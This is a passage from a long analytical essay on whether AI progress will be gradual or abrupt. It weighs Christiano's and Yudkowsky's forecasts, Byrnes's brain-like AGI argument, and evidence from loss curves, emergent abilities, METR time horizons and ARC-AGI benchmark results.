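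Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that we can infer little about progress from the medals. By bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. This also makes it less remarkable that two companies got identical scores.

The path to gold seems to fit Christiano's picture better than the outcome of the forecast does. In 2024 a more specialised Google system scored 28 points with extra time, enough for silver. A year later two rivals reached gold within days of each other, using general-purpose language models. A weaker version came first and several competitors were close behind, so Christiano's mistake was mainly to expect gold later than it came.

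### The wider predictions

Other predictions from 2021 separate the two views less clearly. Christiano expected programming assistants to start out bad and get slightly better with each version until they greatly sped up coding. The assistants have improved enormously since Codex. But Yudkowsky also expected better versions and imitators, though he thought the improvement would come in jumps, so improvement alone favours neither view.

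Spending is more informative. Christiano put AI research at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected research on AI and computer hardware to reach something like trillions before the end. He also imagined a massive expansion of chip manufacturing. Yudkowsky said that his view more or less ruled all this out. By 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly on data centres. That is well short of Christiano's figure, and building data centres is not research, but it is a large move in the direction he predicted.

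World output has kept growing at roughly its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected, but this does not yet test Christiano's central forecast, because he also did not expect AI to have a large effect on the total until fairly late. The forecast could still come true quite quickly, since two ordinary years of 3% growth followed by one of 30% and one of 50% would double output in four years. Christiano's argument implies that years with growth rates like 30% or 50% will come before output first doubles in a single year, while Yudkowsky expects no such years.

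## The argument that one missing insight would cause a jump

Christiano's argument works only if a slightly worse version of a reasoning machine would be useful. Some writers think it wouldn't be, because general reasoning depends on a method that nobody has found yet. Their argument runs as follows:

1. General reasoning has a fairly simple core.
2. Present AI methods lack that core.
3. Whoever finds it can use computing power that already exists.
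4. So ability will jump soon after somebody finds it.

The conclusion also requires an incomplete version of the core to be nearly useless, since otherwise the jump would break up into smaller steps.

### A small genome and a uniform cortex

The human brain is the best evidence for a simple core. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so takes two bits, which makes the whole genome about 775 megabytes. That includes the instructions for building both the brain and the rest of the body.

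Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. He says the units all start with random settings and run more or less the same learning method. Without modification, the same brain design let humans invent farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes asserts that the cortex is uniform without arguing for it in detail, but if he is right, a general learning method exists that researchers have not worked out. He notes that the dozens of theories about what the layers do contradict each other and have produced only toy simulations.

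The small size of the genome is weaker evidence than it seems. Its 775 megabytes should be compared with the instructions for building and training a network, not with the 140 gigabytes of parameters in Chinchilla, because parameters hold what a network has learned, and the genome doesn't hold a person's memories. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a critic estimates that a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern language models work. Thirty pages take up about 90 kilobytes, less than one eight-thousandth of the size of the genome, so if a short description is a sign of a simple core, language models already have one.

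The genome also has room for many separate tricks. Suppose only 1% of it describes how the brain learns, and each trick takes 10 kilobytes to specify. That is still enough for 775 tricks, which researchers might have to discover one at a time. (A genome this large also leaves the brain plenty of room under Legg's theorem that very general predictors must be large.)

The way the brain evolved is a further reason to doubt that its method is all or nothing. Natural selection works through small changes, and most of the changes that built the brain must have been useful when they spread, so simpler versions worked too. However, one change may have brought most of the benefit, and engineers who copy the brain may not add its parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copied a car part by part and added the spark plugs last would go straight from a car that didn't move to one that could do 100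 miles an hour.

### How humans overtook the apes

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, after animals had already had brains for hundreds of millions of years. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two writers' 2008 blog posts arguing about what this implies for AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, and the remaining 5% comes to about 39 megabytes. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Yet only humans have gone to the Moon, so a modest change to a brain may produce an enormous gain in ability.

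Yudkowsky called this only a "light suggestion" of a threshold. Six million years is long enough for many adaptations, so human intelligence could be the sum of a series of changes. He also considered that the decisive change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity. In that case, he would not expect AI to repeat the jump, but would expect early AI to be more effective than the history of apes suggests.

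In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replies that evolution selected for surviving and raising offspring, not for the abilities that later made humans powerful. Chimpanzees were never under much pressure to become better at technology. Similarly, someone who has played the piano for 20 years and then takes up the organ will improve very quickly at the organ, without a jump in their overall keyboard skill. Christiano expects that if evolution had selected for technological ability throughout, it would have produced a series of increasingly capable apes. AI developers do select for useful abilities throughout, so he expects them to find the intermediate stages.

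The AI researcher Richard Ngo has responded that developers may also aim at the wrong target. They can only train a model on something they can measure, such as how well it predicts text, and then hope that more general abilities follow. They may overlook a good idea for years, as most of the field did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in 1969. Developers now test their models on a wide range of paid work, which makes it harder to miss a method that already helps a little. But Ngo's point still has some force, because these tests can't reveal the value of a method that nobody is trying.

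Culture could also explain the human leap. Suppose a group of apes invents one new skill per generation, and each skill has a 90% chance of surviving from one generation to the next. A skill then lasts ten generations on average, and the group has about ten skills at any time. If individuals become only slightly better at copying each other, so that the chance of survival rises to 99%, the group ends up with about 100 skills.

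A short online post, *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, treats the leap from chimpanzees to humans as evidence that the ability to generalise improves in sudden jumps. One reply argues that culture explains the whole leap. A brain goes through billions of learning steps in a lifetime, whereas evolution takes one step per generation. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on some of what they learned, knowledge grew far faster than genes could change, even without a large improvement in individual brains.

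The leap that culture gave humans is poor evidence that AI has a similar leap ahead, because AI has benefited from culture from the start. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, and they train it on the writings of billions of people. But culture could also make a new method more powerful, because the method could immediately learn from books and papers what humans took tens of thousands of years to accumulate.

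The post also cites "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and starts to get new ones right only much later. According to the same reply, this looks sudden mainly because the original graph has a logarithmic time axis. The improvement began about 3% of the way through training. In a run of a million steps, that would be step 30,000, which appears three-quarters of the way along a logarithmic axis.

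### Hanson's thousands of small insights

In the 2008 debate, Hanson rejected the idea of a simple core. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights to be effective, and that these usually come from a large community of toolmakers and users. His example was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he would still have lacked all the small improvements behind it.

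In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody fully understands why New York works so well, and he did not expect anyone to discover a theory that would suddenly make a new city far better than all the others. Cities work because people have got many details right. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that gradual improvement works best.

Neural networks weaken this comparison. Their parts depend on each other in complicated ways, but nobody has to work out how to fit them together, because training adjusts all the parameters at once. Unlike city planners, developers can therefore change the basic design and train a new network from scratch, as they did when they moved from the LSTM to the transformer.

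The two also argued about Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, believed AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible, and said that if a system's design mattered less than its knowledge, a new design was less likely to cause a jump. Yudkowsky thought Cyc did not really know anything about the world. He said he would not fear it even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the Moon.

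Both were partly right. Writing down knowledge by hand did not produce general AI. But language models did need to learn an enormous amount before they became useful, as Lenat would have expected. They learned it by applying a fairly simple method to trillions of words of text. If every good method needs that much data, developers will have time to see a new one improve. A sharper jump would require a method that learns from much less data.

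### Byrnes's brain-like machine

Byrnes expects a method of that kind. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day will have heard about 220 million by the age of 20. The largest model in the earlier scaling table trains on 20 trillion tokens, nearly 100,000 times as many. People also learn by looking and acting, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests much better methods are possible. Byrnes points out that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language without exposure to one. He also notes that a person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone first collecting training data for the task.

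Byrnes guesses that a machine using the brain's method could reach human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train leading language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could perform that many in about 23 days. Once such a machine does anything that clearly points towards general intelligence, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in essentially every field. He thinks this would take two years at most, and that a single training run might be enough. His forecast does not depend on AI systems doing the research, though he thinks that could make the process even faster.

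Byrnes also explains why incomplete versions would not be useful earlier. Language models became useful early because they absorb a great deal of human knowledge by imitating human writing. A brain-like machine would have to work out much more for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Few people would use the new machine until it could do something language models could not. By then, Byrnes argues, it would have nearly everything it needed to surpass people.

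He challenges people who expect smooth progress to name something that would keep such a machine at a middling level for years. Developers could quickly make it larger or faster, or run more copies. If they were missing some detail of how the brain works, they could look for it in 100,000 published papers, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

The critic who commented on the post says the obstacle is computational efficiency. The first working version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain, and closing that gap would take time. Somebody would therefore probably use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, or train it to imitate human work. Byrnes had already argued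 that people don't learn mainly by imitation, since someone who hears a sentence they don't understand will usually ask what it means instead of repeating it. The critic answers that engineers could still use more imitation than the brain does if it made the machine useful sooner.

They also disagree about AlphaZero. Byrnes thinks it shows that a system that can teach itself to play at a human level needs little extra work to go far beyond it. The critic estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero's play by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the average) to strongly superhuman play (7.5 above) would therefore take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI close to the best human level, the critic expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same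 improvement would take about 40,000 times as much computation.

Whether there is a jump depends heavily on how large the first useful version is. If it already filled a large data centre, getting 40,000 times as much effective computation would take between four and five years at the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year. But if it ran on ten chips, its developers could get a 10,000-fold increase almost at once by moving it to 100,000 chips. Byrnes expects small groups with toy models to find the new method. The critic expects companies with large clusters to make it useful while it is still inefficient. The critic's scenario seems more likely if those companies notice the idea in time.

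Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook an extremely profitable technology for years after it becomes possible. He offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions, but neither had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it. His comparison with the Riemann Hypothesis, a $1 million prize problem about prime numbers that remains unsolved, is better because mathematicians have searched for a proof for more than 160 years, and the proof could still turn out to be short.

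### What a thousandfold saving would release

Suppose a company has a cluster of 100,000 chips. With the old method, an AI that works at the speed of a person needs 100 chips, so the cluster can run 1,000 copies. If a new method needs only a thousandth of the computation, each chip can run ten copies, and the same cluster can run a million. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would do as much as about 4.2 million people working 40 hours each.

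The number might be lower. If each copy needed all of a chip's memory, the cluster could run only 100,000. A method that takes less compute to train may not take less to run. And a million copies of a mediocre researcher might not solve a problem that requires a brilliant one. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 when he said that four chimpanzees do not equal one human.

Making training a thousand times more efficient would still help the company find improvements. A training run that used to occupy the whole cluster for 100 days would take 2.4 hours, so the company could try 1,000 different versions in the time it used to take to train one.

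Even so, a thousandfold gain would be a smaller discontinuity than it sounds. Algorithmic efficiency has been improving about threefold a year, so the gain equals 6.3 years of progress, less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Byrnes's forecast is more extreme. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that growth continued after 2022, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 250,000 times as much computation as his brain-like machine. A gain of that size equals 11 years of progress in efficiency, even if the machine were no more capable than the models of 2026.

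The overhang also grows while the idea remains undiscovered. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be about 1,000 times larger in five years, so a discovery made then could use far more computing power. The discoverer would still need access to that power, and renting 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour would cost $4.8 million a day. A large AI company could start using the new method immediately, but a small group would probably have to find a partner first, and might reveal the idea in the process.

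### Whether anyone could see it coming

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. The current paradigm is to train a large transformer on human data, refine it in several stages, and then keep its parameters fixed. An evolution adds something many researchers are already working on, such as better memory or the ability to keep learning after training. A paradigm shift would be a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. Genewein and colleagues consider it "near impossible" to predict such shifts or their effects.

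They also report a fairly broad consensus that the current paradigm is not enough for human-level general intelligence. This supports the second premise of the argument for a jump, but not necessarily the first. The missing abilities, such as continual learning and working memory, could all result from one missing core. But if they are separate problems, researchers will probably solve them at different times, and each solution will make existing models somewhat better.

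Even if nobody can predict a particular shift, we can estimate how often shifts happen. If ideas as important as the transformer arrive at random about once every ten years, the chance of one in any given year is roughly 10%, whether or not current research looks promising. We cannot infer from this rate how large the resulting jump would be, and the transformer caused no jump when it arrived.

Genewein and colleagues think a shift is most likely to come after the current paradigm reaches its limits. If so, slow progress just before the shift would be poor evidence against a jump. By then, companies might have enormous data centres and little reason to keep using them for the old method, so they could easily switch to the new one.

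### Whether reasoning models were such an insight

The most recent candidate for a key insight is using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. A model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in 2024, and scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly.

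Reinforcement learning in some ways fits the argument for a jump, because the idea is simple and developers could apply it to models they had already trained. But it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will have about ten successes to learn from after 1,000 attempts, while one that solves it once in a trillion will almost certainly have none. Reinforcement learning therefore depended on years of progress in pretraining, and would have achieved much less with the language models of 2019.

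Genewein and colleagues count written-out reasoning as an evolution of the current paradigm. Byrnes doesn't think it is the missing core either. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, even with this kind of training, though he doesn't defend the claim in his post. In his view, their power comes almost entirely from imitating people, so it is unclear how to take them far beyond existing human knowledge.

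The results of 2026 count against such a limit, at least in fields where people or programs can check the answers. Besides the candidate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. None of this meets Byrnes's test for general intelligence, which is to start a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. A company may not find out for years whether a decision was right, so running one provides much less feedback for reinforcement learning than solving a mathematics problem does.

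Reasoning models also had a small overhang, because developers had used relatively little computing power on reinforcement learning and could increase it quickly without buying more chips. If it started at 1% of a training budget, for example, raising it to half would be a fiftyfold increase, which would have taken nearly three years at the usual growth rate of fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning, have now begun to match or exceed pretraining in computing power used. Most of the easy increase is therefore over, and further growth depends on larger budgets or more efficient methods.

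## What the measurements show: smooth trends and sudden gains

Reinforcement learning raised mathematics scores within months, although the log loss of the underlying language models hardly changed. At other times, loss has fallen steadily but an ability has appeared suddenly. This can happen when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If an AI gets each of ten steps right with probability p, its chance of success is p¹⁰, which is 11% at p = 0.8, 35% at p = 0.9 and 90% at p = 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the log loss on each correct step by only 0.14 bits.

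A pass mark can also make steady improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical account of deep learning, describes tests that convert a continuous score into a pass or a fail. For example, a model's average score might rise by one point for every tenfold increase in training computation, while individual attempts vary around that average with a standard deviation of half a point. If the pass mark is 5, a model averaging 3 passes about once in 30,000 attempts. At averages of 4, 5 and 6, the pass rates are 2%, 50% and 98%. The average score rises by one point at each step, but nearly all the change in the pass rate comes in the last two steps.

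### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger language models had it and smaller ones did not. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, quotes their test for tasks that a model learns from a few examples in its prompt. An ability is emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks in its list of emergent abilities. If such abilities really appear without warning, we can learn little about what a larger model will do by measuring smaller ones.

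Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. Researchers often counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right one exactly, which makes a ten-digit answer much like the ten-step task above. When researchers instead measured the probability the model gave each correct token, the curve was smooth. One reply to *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* makes the same point about BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, where more precise scoring also made the improvements look smoother.

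Later work has qualified this reply. Du and colleagues plotted performance against a model's loss instead of its size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they concluded that some abilities appear only when the loss falls to a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains even when performance is scored continuously. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes performance as staying at chance until the loss crosses the threshold and then improving steadily.

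That is a bend in the curve, which is less dramatic than a jump, but it still makes Schaeffer's result less reassuring for forecasters. They can use a smooth loss curve to predict when models will start to succeed at a task only if they know the threshold for that task. Otherwise, they see only models guessing at random and can't tell whether the threshold is one generation away or five.

The disagreement is also partly about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that many researchers call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it, as with reasoning by analogy. Such an ability may still arrive gradually. The paper also cites an argument that larger models do better on these tests because they are predictably better at using examples in a prompt. If so, gains that seemed separate and surprising would all come from one predictable improvement.

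Schaeffer and his co-authors seem to have been right about many of the original graphs, but the sudden gains could still be important. A customer who needs a working program can't use one in which only 90% of the lines are correct, so exact match is the right score for that customer.

### Abrupt changes inside a network

*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and if researchers can find the mechanism responsible. They have found one in the case of induction heads.

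An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. If a story has mentioned "Captain Hargreaves" once, the head makes "Hargreaves" more likely the next time "Captain" appears. This takes heads in two layers. A head in the earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "Hargreaves" is labeled "preceded by Captain". A head in the later layer searches for that label and copies the word it finds.

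Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 transformers as they trained. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* reports that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the change, the models gained less than 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) per token from having more preceding text. Olsson's team linked the sudden improvement to the formation of induction heads. A pass/fail threshold cannot have produced this result, because the measure is a difference in log loss.

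Grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only later succeeds on new ones, is more ambiguous. Researchers analysed a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 110 + 5 = 2. It treated each number as an angle and added by rotating, which is a real change of method from memorising a table of sums. But the rotating mechanism had developed gradually over a long time while the network still failed on new sums. Its score on those sums rose sharply only when the memorised answers faded and the mechanism could determine the network's answers.

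*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in miniature models, so they don't require great size. These discontinuities happen within a single training run. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens goes through the induction-head change in the first 0.025% of its training. Every modern language model has gone through this change before anyone uses it, so it causes no jump between one model and the next. Abrupt changes of this kind would matter for takeoff only if an important one fell between two generations of models. A smooth loss curve may be the sum of thousands of small abrupt changes that happen at different times.

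### The loss of OpenAI's models since 2022

Companies used to keep the losses of their best commercial models secret, so outsiders could not compare loss with ability in those models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Pachocki argues that training better predictors drives most progress in AI, and that companies should use loss to agree on shared limits.

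*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. It reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as about five years at the old one. The fitted line gets steeper in February but has no gap, so the loss began falling faster rather than dropping all at once. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

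Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Yet in that time reasoning models learned to solve olympiad problems. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same point on 4 December by comparing the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

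| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Kaplan found the same in Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is at most about five times as many as GPT-4 took.

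The loss had stalled because companies had stopped prioritizing pretraining, not because it was close to the floor in the scaling laws. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. GPT-5 used less computation for pretraining than GPT-4.5. When companies made pretraining a priority again, the loss resumed falling.

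Pachocki's account of which abilities appeared at each level of loss resembles the thresholds that Du and colleagues described. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models acquired what Pachocki considers transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He says nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which level. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He drew up the list afterwards, so it cannot show that the thresholds are sharp, but it is good evidence that the people with the best data on loss could not use it to predict abilities.

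The curve may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 900 with the new one, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the curve makes progress around 2024 look smaller than it was. The steep fall in 2026 would need another explanation, unless the tokenizer changed again.

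### How large the jump of 2024 was

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that it does not depend on any single one. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in May 2026, counts 37. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, cannot simply average the scores, because a test that was hard for GPT-4 may be trivial for current models. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability increases relative to the test's difficulty. It then estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, using models that have taken both easy and hard tests to place those tests on the same scale.

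This calculation reverses the pass-mark example by working back from pass rates that rise suddenly to an underlying score that may have risen steadily. Combining dozens of tests also reduces the effect of a leap on any one of them, so a jump in the index is stronger evidence of sudden progress than a jump on a single benchmark.

The index contains one good candidate for a sudden gain. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and by June 2024 the record had risen to 130.0, a rate of 3.3 points a year. By September 2024 the record was 135.9, a further gain of 5.9 points that would have taken about 1.8 years at the earlier rate. But the record then kept climbing at around 15 points a year, and at that rate the same gain takes only 0.4 years.

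After subtracting the 0.23 years that passed, the discontinuity, as AI Impacts defines it, is about 1.6 years on the earlier baseline and two months on the later one. Its size also depends on the end date. By December 2024 the record was 142.3, and the rise since June was worth a little over three years of progress at the earlier rate, after subtracting the time elapsed. All three figures are well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

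When OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, forecasters had only the earlier baseline, so the surprise was real at the time. Epoch AI later compared several curves with the data and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. One simple idea therefore seems to have caused both a small jump and lasting faster progress, and the faster progress has mattered far more.

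Progress may have accelerated further since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, describes a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Looking only at Anthropic's released models, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from early 2026, and no other change in pace. When the unreleased models were included, the jump became part of a faster trend. If a company trains three models, each slightly better than the last, and releases only the third, the public sees a jump even though progress inside the company was gradual.

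### METR's time horizons

METR measures ability in time instead of points. IEEE Spectrum explains that researchers time people on tasks of varying difficulty, give the same tasks to a model, and find the length of task that it completes half the time. In METR's first analysis, this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

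The ten-step example shows why such a measure tends to look smooth. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. At 99% it can manage 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 690. If developers cut the error rate by the same percentage every year, the horizon grows by a constant factor, which appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. But a firm that needs AI to do one particular eight-hour task sees years of failure followed by success. Similarly, Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2025 were only incrementally better but crossed an "invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable.

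The measurements have become much less precise as models have improved. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left little evidence for an upper limit. The estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, was about half that for Opus 4.6, at around 6 hours, which is within that range. The apparent doubling in two months might therefore be real, or there might have been almost no improvement. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this chart can't be used to confirm or rule out a jump in 2026.

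METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Ramez Naam compares the chart with records of how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. By Naam's rule of thumb, each doubling of the 80% horizon takes five points on Epoch's index. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points, which is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

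Some of the gap is a matter of definition, since METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Employees also probably give harder work to better models, which would lower the measured success rate. Neither explanation obviously accounts for a factor of 33, so the chart is more reliable as a record of relative progress than as a guide to what an AI can do unaided in an office.

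### The ARC-AGI tests

None of these measures tests induction directly. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series to do that. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, emphasises that every puzzle has a different rule, though the rules share some concepts, so memorising solutions doesn't help much.

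Language models barely improved at first, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, and 90.4% on the harder second version. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half, using one gaming graphics card. He reports 44% on the first version's public puzzles but only 7% on the second's. So a method that uses little compute can learn many simple rules from little data, but it does not yet extend to more complicated ones.

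The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games and that every leading model scored below 1%. In the revised launch results, Opus 4.6 had the best score, at 0.50%.

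Scores rose quickly after that. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and writes that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. In July, Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scoring formula exaggerates how sudden this was. For each level, the score is

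(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, not 10%. Imagine an AI that solves every level and halves its number of actions with each new version. Starting from eight times the human number, it would score 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100%. The real sequence of 1.5%, 7.8%, 30% and 63% is not very different. Efficiency can't be the whole explanation, however, because a level that the AI fails to finish scores nothing. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before.

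The software around the model, called a harness, made as much difference as a new generation of models. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gain for the earlier model, from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a tripling in its title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

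Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to everyone and nobody built them for the test. In effect, GPT-5.6 Sol had an overhang of its own. It could already infer many of the rules, but it lost its reasoning after each move. A modest change to its memory let it use that ability at once, without new training. Such jumps are easy to produce, but what the model has already learned limits their size.

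ARC Prize also reports that Astra represented each game as a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the pieces. This is close to the recommended method in the theory of induction, which is to look for a short program that reproduces the observations.

### Whether companies train for the tests

Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) attributes sudden rises in test scores, from near zero to near perfect, to companies deciding that a test is worth the effort. Companies treat each published test as a goal. They can't train on the actual questions, but they pay up to millions of dollars for data that look practically identical. Lambert thought that AI was spreading into new areas one at a time, and that abilities in the areas already measured were continuing to improve without accelerating.

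The July record on ARC-AGI-3 gives this some support. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well with common game mechanics and could state one puzzle's hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that mixed rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

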